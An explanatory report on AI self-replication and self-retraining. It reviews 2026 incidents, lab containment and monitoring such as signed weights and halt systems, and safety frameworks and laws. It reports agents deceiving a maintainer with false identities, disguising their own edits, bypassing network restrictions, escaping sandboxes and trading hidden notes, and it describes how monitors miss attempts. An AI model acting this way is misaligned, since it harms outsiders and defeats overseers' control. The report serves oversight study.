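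In earlier experiments by Anthropic, leading models took harmful actions against the people they worked for in some simulated conflicts. The company has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour. A study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, however, found no confirmed case of sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company.

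### Agents with nothing to do

A model with a standing tendency to spread or improve itself might show it when it has no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. It could store notes for the next cycle and message a human operator.

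In seven of the 18 runs the agent gave itself a project. One agent, built on OpenAI's o3, designed a search algorithm inspired by ants, wrote a program to test it and looked for bugs, although it had no way of running the program. In four runs the agent experimented on itself. An agent built on Gemini predicted what its first action in the next cycle would be, and got it wrong. In the other seven runs the agent mostly wrote philosophy about its own nature. All the runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all those with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

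No agent tried to continue beyond its session or asked for more abilities. This is mildly reassuring because, although the agents had no command line and so couldn't have copied or retrained themselves, they could have asked the operator for one. However, the prompt described them as designed for "continuous exploration", which may have steered them towards harmless curiosity. The sample of 18 runs is also small. Even if each run had a 15% chance of producing such a request, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The models also date from 2025, and agents have become much more persistent since.

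### What agents did on the real internet

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about motive in one respect, because nobody designed them to bring out the behaviour. In July, UK AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models, asking each agent to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

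In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent also used an anonymity service to get around some of the website's network restrictions.

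According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs a faulty prompt led it to think that no permitted solution existed, which probably encouraged it to look elsewhere. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

One detail comes a little closer to self-replication. An agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same exercise, with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Personality self-replicators would pass notes to each other in much the same way, but here AISI, not the first agent, started the later agents as part of its test.

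In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as simulated. To test how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, went back to the point just before the attack and edited the agent's summary of its work so far. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, when asked directly, it mostly acknowledged that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. It still attacked in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

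Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion allowed the task to continue. For example, it took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in circumstances where their own answers acknowledged the harm. Asking a model whether it would copy itself is therefore an unreliable way to predict whether it will.

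Anthropic reached a similar view of four other incidents, in which faulty set-ups had connected its security tests to the internet. In one, Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package. It needed an email address to do so, and a phone number to register the address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. METR lists making money among the abilities for autonomous replication.

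The actions Anthropic disclosed in October were milder. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and reaching data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for opening web pages. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. In these cases, Claude treated a restriction as an obstacle to the job even when the stakes were low, and some of the cases arose outside formal testing.

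No agent in the July incident or the October cases retrained itself, trained any model on data it had found, or set up a working copy of itself. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre pointed out in Scientific American that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment during another test, unlike the agents in the Anthropic, Meta and AISI incidents. Axios concluded that even OpenAI's agents appeared to be trying to complete their assigned evaluation.

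There appears to be no publicly documented case of a system retraining or copying itself against its owner's wishes without anyone telling it to. The largest published search, by Anthropic, covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing as severe as its four incidents. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that started a training run on the company's machines.

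### A stable aim, a means to a task, or a story

People explain this kind of behaviour in three ways. A model may have a stable aim, such as persisting or gaining power, that it brings to every job. It may break rules only as a means to the task in front of it. Or it may be imitating stories about AI, of which its training data contain a great many. The explanations differ in what they predict when the situation changes:

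| Change | Stable aim | Means to a task | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes its job | Attempts continue | Attempts stop | Little effect |
| An easier, permitted method becomes available | Attempts continue | The agent uses that method | Little effect |
| The instructions become dull instead of dramatic | Little effect | Little effect | Attempts become rarer |
| Overseers seem to be absent | More attempts | More only if overseers would have blocked the job | Depends on the story |

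Most of the evidence fits the second explanation best. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into other companies' systems, then stopped once it had identified them as unrelated to its exercise. A model with a wider aim would have had a reason to stay. The incident is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model usually carried on with the attack when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

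UK AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its security tests, but more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. It attributes much of the difference between models to training. If a stable aim came with intelligence, as the theory of instrumental convergence might lead one to expect, it should become more visible as models improve. Newer models have instead behaved better in some cases and worse in others. In Anthropic's simulation of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors did.

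Imitation probably explains some of what Szeider saw, and he thinks that the agents' philosophising reflects their training data. It is a weaker explanation for the incidents, which arose during routine technical work. The threat of shutdown in the Kubernetes experiment was the most story-like element in any of these tests, and it made almost no difference. Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which would give agents the same opportunity to copy themselves, worded plainly in one version and dramatically in another.

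A stable aim is harder to rule out than the other two, because a capable system that had one might behave well whenever it suspected a test. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, who think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence against such an aim in newer models than in older ones.

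If the second explanation is right, the accounts agent has no standing reason to secretly copy itself to another server. It could still retrain itself, because its owner told it to reduce errors and fine-tuning on the corrected invoices would probably do that. It might treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR's May 2026 report on unauthorised deployments inside AI companies found that models could start small ones but not keep them hidden for long, and that their most likely motive would be to get more computing power for an assigned task. The accounts agent would have a similar motive to copy itself if it had invoices due on Monday and the firm planned to switch off its server on Friday.

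## Oversight inside the companies that train the models

The surest way to stop an agent from copying itself before Friday's shutdown is to leave it no means of doing so. Developers also try to train away the motives for copying, but OpenAI accepts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet rely on alignment training alone to prevent harm during research. Most other safeguards leave the system's motives unchanged and target another of the six premises.

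| Safeguard | Premise it works against | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rights to run a model and to train it | The system can reach its weights and train them | Prevent training on a machine the company does not manage |
| Human approval and a record for every change of weights | Nobody notices in time | Reveal a fault that the approver cannot see |
| Signed weights | The system can put altered weights into service | Control what other people's machines will run |
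| Limits on outgoing data | The system can run where nobody can switch it off | Hold back small files, or weights that are already public |
| Training without live internet | The system can find new data, or a way out | Protect a model whose job requires the internet |
| Tests after each update, with old versions kept | Nobody notices in time | Find a fault that no test covers |
| Monitoring and a fast halt | Nobody notices and stops it in time | Stop a copy running elsewhere |

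### Running a model without the right to change it

The accounts agent needs to send text to its model and get text back. It does not need to open the weight file, replace it or start a training job. A careful administrator would run the model as a separate service, with files that the agent's account can neither read nor alter. The administrator would also control the settings file that names the model, because a retrained version does nothing until the harness switches to it. These restrictions would not make the agent worse at processing invoices.

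The firm uses an open-weight model, so even if it locks the file, the agent could download the same weights again and train those. The firm therefore also has to deny the agent permission to start jobs on its chips and limit what the agent can spend on rented ones.

Separation is harder at an AI company, where many agents have the job of training models. The company can let them train small experimental models but keep the weights of its leading models in a store they cannot write to. This restriction depends on the software that enforces it. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them, then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

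### Approving and signing each version

An approval step lets a person refuse a new version before it goes into service. A useful record of each change would list the starting weights, the training data, the test results and the person who approved it. The system that made the change must not be able to edit the record.

People could not approve everything that agents do at a large AI company. Anthropic found that human review of code became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change. After trying the reviewer on past work, Anthropic estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

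Changes to the weights of a model in service are much rarer than changes to code. An accounts agent that retrained itself every month would need only 12 approvals a year. The harder problem is that the approver may not know what to look for. A model can pass on a trait through lists of numbers that look harmless, so reading the training data does not guarantee a safe result.

Signing makes it possible to enforce the approver's decision. A program calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the whole weight file. If *w* stands for the weights and *H* for the hash function, then for any altered weights *w*′ it is practically certain that

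*H*(*w*′) ≠ *H*(*w*).

The approver signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Before loading a model, the server recalculates the fingerprint and uses the matching public key to check the signature. If the agent had altered even one of the 27 billion weights, the server would refuse to load the file. Phones use the same method to reject altered software updates. The signature must also cover any weights that LoRA adds, and the secret key must be stored where the agent cannot reach it.

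A signature proves that somebody approved a version, but not that the version is safe. It also doesn't protect the agent's memory and instructions. A firm could sign the instructions, but an agent's notes have to change as it works, and agents have lost safeguards through their notes while their weights stayed the same.

### Keeping the weights in

Limits on outgoing data work best for the largest models. Suppose a company allows no more than 10 gigabytes a day to leave the part of its network that holds the weights. These are the times the limit would impose:

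| What would leave | Size | Time at 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| A model with 5 trillion weights | 10 terabytes | 1,000 days |
| A model with 1 trillion weights | 2 terabytes | 200 days |
| The accounts agent's model | 54 gigabytes | 5.4 days |
| Its LoRA changes | Up to 1 gigabyte | Under 2.5 hours |
| An agent's instructions and notes | About 50 kilobytes | Under a second |

Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut the times for whole models by three quarters, but the largest would still take 250 days. The limit is therefore a good defence for a closed model. It is much less effective for the accounts agent, because its original weights are already public and only the small files would have to be copied out. The firm might still want the limit to protect its invoices.

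The limit also has to allow legitimate traffic. A model that answers millions of customers sends out a lot of text, so the company would need to keep the servers that answer customers separate from where it stores and trains the model's weights.

### Taking training offline

After the July breach, OpenAI decided to train its most capable models without a connection to the internet. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes three barriers in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A sandbox limits what the model can access, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

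On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search for information in a stored copy of the web. After failing to reach a real search engine, it found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours after that.

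OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, and by then the company had added blocks at two independent layers. The agent had put questions to a chatbot, which falls far short of moving its weights. But two and a half hours is nearly as long as Palisade's chain of copies took to spread to three more machines.

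The incident also tested OpenAI's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. This is a reasonable argument for having several safeguards, but only if they fail for different reasons.

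OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each increase in a model's ability can bring behaviour that earlier evidence did not cover. Engineers who write a safety case for an aircraft can assume that it will not learn new behaviour during a flight.

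OpenAI also had its strongest models attack its own containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. It is much better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses itself, but the results make it hard to believe that the next version of the containment will have none. OpenAI now repeats the attacks continually.

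Taking a system offline cuts off new data from outside and the easiest way out, but the system could still retrain itself on data already inside the company. The accounts agent could work with internet access to perhaps just the firm's email and its bank's website, and it would still have the folder of corrected invoices to retrain on.

### Watching for trouble and stopping it

OpenAI's earlier monitoring concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest, which left gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that before the July breach, agents had exchanged notes for months on a message board that employees did not know about. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the magazine that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

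OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new monitoring system in August. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. By November the system covered all use of frontier models in research and all internal use of tools.

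An invented example shows why OpenAI uses several stages. Suppose agents do a million jobs a day and try to escape in ten of them. A detector that catches 95% of real attempts and wrongly flags one harmless job in a thousand will produce about 1,010 alerts, of which fewer than ten are real. If a second stage keeps 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about nine real and ten false alerts remain. People can investigate 19 cases properly, but probably not a thousand. However, the second stage also raises the share of attempts missed from 5% to about 10%.

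OpenAI stops jobs through a system it calls Control Room, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026). To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. The software may reuse a recent result of that check, so stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the model's output stops too. Control Room covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research jobs.

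The stop on 20 September was slow because people took a long time to decide on it, so a faster switch would have made little difference. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If the September alert was in that class, the teams took about five times that limit. The company now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. This removes the human delay in the clearest cases, but it will occasionally stop an expensive run unnecessarily.

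Control Room works because the model depends on OpenAI's own machines for every piece of output. A copy on a rented server would not depend on them, so the halt has to come before the copy starts working elsewhere. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a 35-second halt leaves plenty of time if somebody decides quickly.

An accountancy department cannot afford anything like this, but its problem is easier because the accounts agent's normal work does not involve training models. If the firm's graphics chip is busy at three in the morning, or a new 54-gigabyte file appears, a simple alert is enough to get somebody to look. The administrator can then stop the service from an account the agent does not control.

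### Testing the new version and keeping the old one

Nothing in the first table makes it less likely that a system's goals will survive retraining. A developer that has given a model good goals wants them to survive. Developers test an updated model for unwanted changes by comparing it with the old version, so they may miss a bad goal that both versions share.

A test can also be too unlike the model's real work. Before OpenAI lets staff use a new model outside its research environment, it replays records of past work done with Codex, its coding assistant, to see what the new model would do. This should also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. The accounts firm could do the same with old invoices, as long as it included cases in which a supplier had asked to change its bank details.

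Storing old versions costs little. A year of monthly versions of the accounts agent would take up 648 gigabytes if it retrained every weight, and at most about 66 gigabytes if it used LoRA. Knowing which version to go back to is harder. After the September incident, OpenAI decided not to restart the affected run. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that the company would begin a new run with more alignment training, although the old one already penalised this sort of escape. A version saved the day before the incident might well have had the same tendency to escape.

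Some faults appear only in real use. In July, OpenAI paused staff access to a model it had trained for very long tasks, after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not covered. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when the company replayed some of these cases with new monitoring, it caught considerably more of the actions, and those it missed were of low severity. In one missed case, the model had explored other machines without a good reason. OpenAI later restored limited access.

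Companies' internal use of their own models deserves more attention than it gets. At this stage, OpenAI's model can reach the internet, the company's source code, its internal messages and some of its infrastructure. The company relies less on isolation than it did during training, and more on alignment, filters and monitoring. The model therefore has the most access to what it would need to change itself before its public release, when there are fewer physical barriers around it than in training.

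Outsiders have begun to check some of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that will assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators can see evidence that a public test would not reveal, but the company still decides what to do about it.

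### Replication leaves the safety frameworks

The leading companies publish frameworks that set out which abilities would require stronger safeguards. Autonomous replication was prominent in the early versions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, made it a trigger for ASL-3, the third of the company's AI Safety Levels. As Air and colleagues describe, version 2.0 in 2024 turned the trigger into a "checkpoint", which would lead to more evaluation but would not by itself require ASL-3 safeguards. Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. The latest version that Anthropic lists, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

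OpenAI made a similar change in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, moving replication from a "tracked" category, which can hold up a release, to a research category, which cannot. The company tracks only risks it considers plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, included a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself. By the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind had removed that threshold and added exploratory levels for models that might be able to reason their way around human control.

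All three companies kept thresholds for automated AI research:

| Company | Autonomous replication | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trigger in 2023, checkpoint in 2024, dropped from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026 | AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Research category | High: as useful as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated research |
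| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Threshold in 2024, later removed | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, or can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

Reasonable arguments support the change. Anthropic judged that the ability to replicate did not by itself call for ASL-3 safeguards, and a model that could automate AI research could probably do the engineering needed to copy itself. Withholding a closed model because it can install Qwen on another machine would also achieve little, since Qwen can already do that.

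Palisade's tests showed that models were getting good at replication just as the companies stopped treating it as a reason to delay a release. Even if the old threshold was badly designed, a company can keep measuring the ability to replicate without basing a release decision on one test.

The remaining thresholds don't cover cases like the accounts agent, which could retrain itself for about $30 without speeding up AI research at all. Stopping it would depend on ordinary permissions, approvals and monitoring.

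OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development for models at the Critical level, which covers the most serious dangers. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August, evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity contributed to a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company is now rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

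### When has a company reached its threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is hard to apply because a company can measure the pace of progress only after some time has passed. If the pace doubles in January and the company needs six months of results to confirm the change, by July the company will have made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which the company bases this claim on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest model, that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about where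 the research is heading and the second is about one model.

METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic recognised the crossing almost four months late. This possible delay is a strong argument for acting on forecasts, as the company did in November, and for letting outsiders check them.

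The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair Max Tegmark criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll. Their objection applies to any framework that lets a company keep developing AI as long as it adds safeguards. Such a framework cannot help if the safeguards take longer to build than the models.

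### The case for being able to slow down

Anthropic had accepted part of that argument in June. It wrote that rare faults in today's models could become more frequent and less understood as models built their successors, until people lost control. It thought the world should therefore have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society's institutions and alignment research could catch up.

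Anthropic wants the option of a pause because it thinks a pause would be hard to do well. If only careful developers stopped, less careful ones could overtake them. Several leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic points to the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but such arrangements took decades to build. Training runs are also much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could gain the lead. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did too and there were a reliable way to check.

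One objection is that this promise requires nothing of Anthropic until everybody else agrees. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had once made a stronger commitment, to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but weakened that language in February. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it an obvious reason to prefer a promise that binds it only if its rivals agree.

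Anthropic also argues that a pause by one laboratory would do little except change which company leads. That is probably right about the industry's pace, but Anthropic undervalues what a company can do for its own safety. OpenAI paused alone in August and again in September, and used the time to strengthen its containment. Neither pause required a treaty, and OpenAI is still a leading developer.

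Anthropic's chief executive has since argued for slowing AI development but not stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes safe development is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He favours outside evaluators and speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports pacing, through government measures and joint action by the companies.

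A limit on the pace of AI development is an alternative to full speed or a complete stop, but someone has to decide what to measure. A limit on the size of training runs would miss improvements in method, while a limit on capability would depend on tests that may lag behind what the models can do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027.

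Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This gives Anthropic more time to test a model before millions of people can use it. But it does not by itself halt training or internal use, when a model could most easily reach its own weights.

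Self-retraining would also be hard to cover in an agreement between companies. Inspectors might notice a training run that occupies ten thousand chips for weeks, but they would have little chance of noticing one like the accounts agent's, which needs one chip for 11 hours. They would have to rely on the company's own records to learn of it.

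## Laws, computing providers and responses to an escaped copy

Inspectors who found such a run in a company's records would still need a rule to judge whether it was allowed. People have proposed rules on self-improving and self-copying systems since at least 2017, but wording them is harder than it seems.

### What a ban would forbid

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference that year and have since collected 5,720 signatures. Under Principle 22, systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity should be subject to "strict safety and control measures", which is well short of a ban. Because the principle depends on what the designers intended, it would not cover the accounts agent, which was built to process invoices, even if the agent retrained itself every night.

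In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed a much stricter rule in Beijing. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would ban any system able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. To enforce it, governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems will not break the rule.

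This is a rule about capability, and if it is read literally, AI systems have already broken it. Qwen3.6-27B installed working copies of itself in a third of the Palisade trials where it did not refuse. Palisade had asked it to, but the copying did not require anyone's approval. A company with a closed model can comply in a looser sense by denying the model access to its own weights. The developer of an open-weight model can't guarantee even that, because whoever downloads the model decides what it can access.

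The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line. This rule restricts conduct, so a system may be able to copy itself as long as it doesn't do so without permission. That is much easier to comply with than a ban on the ability itself, but the rule doesn't cover self-improvement.

Three ordinary cases show how differently the wordings work:

| Case | Asilomar principle | Beijing statement | Ban on unauthorised self-replication |
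|---|---|---|---|
| A busy service automatically adds copies of itself | Probably covered, so it needs controls such as a limit on copies | Allowed only if a setting chosen in advance counts as approval and assistance | Allowed, because the owner chose the setting |
| The accounts agent, told to reduce errors, retrains itself in place | Not covered, because nobody designed it to do this | Forbidden, because nobody explicitly approved the retraining | Not covered, because there is no extra copy |
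| A model writes its successor's training data at its company's request | Covered if the cycle could lead to rapid improvement | Allowed, because people approve the work and take part | Not covered |

The Beijing statement's rule works for the second case but has weaknesses in the other two. Automatic scaling is harmless when the owner has set a limit and can delete the copies, but nobody assists with each copy, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid a routine feature of cloud computing. The third case could be part of the process that first made people worry about self-improvement, yet the rule permits it as long as someone approves it. A person who had to approve 96 updates in an eight-hour day would have five minutes for each.

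The statement also leaves unclear whether "itself" covers a personality self-replicator, which copies its text files but none of its weights. Claude Opus 4.6 would arguably not have broken the Beijing rule by installing Qwen without permission, because the new system was neither a copy nor of similar ability.

A more workable rule would specify which acts need approval and who must give it. For example, it could bar a system from putting changed weights or an additional copy into service unless a named person had approved that version or set a numerical limit beforehand. An instruction to achieve some result, such as fewer errors, would not count as approval of every way of achieving it. This rule would settle the first two cases but not the third, where the approver might not understand what the training data will do.

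### What binds developers in Europe

The European Union's AI Act imposes obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The obligations are mandatory, but companies can meet them by following the European Commission's voluntary code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* and assumed that it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies.

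*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines this as the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes includes self-replication, self-improvement and a model autonomously creating or improving other AI models. Signatories must assess the risk fully before they put a model on the market, and run lighter tests at set points throughout its life, including during development.

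The code also treats a model as a possible insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Signatories must keep a register of every device that stores an unreleased model's weights, set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage, and encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. They must also make it harder to extract the weights through the software that uses them, for example by limiting the output rate.

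If a model removes its own weights from secure storage, known as self-exfiltration, the company must report this to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The definition of self-exfiltration includes a model's access to its stored weights as well as their transfer. A model that opened its own weight file without permission to retrain itself could therefore trigger a report even if it didn't transfer the weights.

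### What binds developers in California

*California Senate Bill 53* became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, but most of its duties fall only on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

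The law places unusual emphasis on the period before a model's release. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

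The two sets of rules differ most over incidents in which nobody gets hurt:

| Incident | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|
| A model moves its weights to an outside server, with no injury | Report within 5 days | No report, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk |
| A model alters its own weights without permission, with no injury | Probably report within 5 days, as access to stored weights | The same as above |
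| People lose control of a model and somebody dies | Report within 10 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

California counts unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model could therefore copy itself to a rented server and earn money there without its developer having to tell the state, as long as nobody was hurt and the model had not used deception to get out. The European rule seems clearly better here, because a report would be most useful before anybody is hurt.

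Neither set of rules fits the models that have actually copied themselves in tests. If Qwen3.6-27B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the amount used for the earlier Qwen3, its training took about

6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is below both thresholds. The accounts agent's fine-tuning run would add 1.6 × 10¹⁹, a difference too small to notice. The rules also concern developers, so the firm that runs the accounts agent would have no duty under either of them to report that its agent had retrained itself or gone missing. California's law does require an official review of its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so the threshold could change.

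### Proposals in Washington and London

Several bills in Congress would go further, but none has become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December 2026, the three main proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
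|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and power to block a model, but no binding federal safety standards | Introduced in the House in July and since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Require government approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

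Of these measures, the SAFE AI Act's limit on the growth of capabilities comes closest to a rule on recursive self-improvement. Its embedded evaluators would also have the best chance of noticing a model that changed itself before release. The MONITOR Act's approval would apply only at release, which is too late for that. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

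The FRONTIER Act has moved fastest. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, seven weeks after a longer discussion draft. But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

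An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has the definition that best fits self-retraining. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Its "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that alters its safety constraints without authorisation or subverts attempts to oversee it or shut it down (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026, *AI Loss of Control Risk*). An accounts agent that retrained itself and so removed its check on bank details would arguably meet the first part, whatever its reason.

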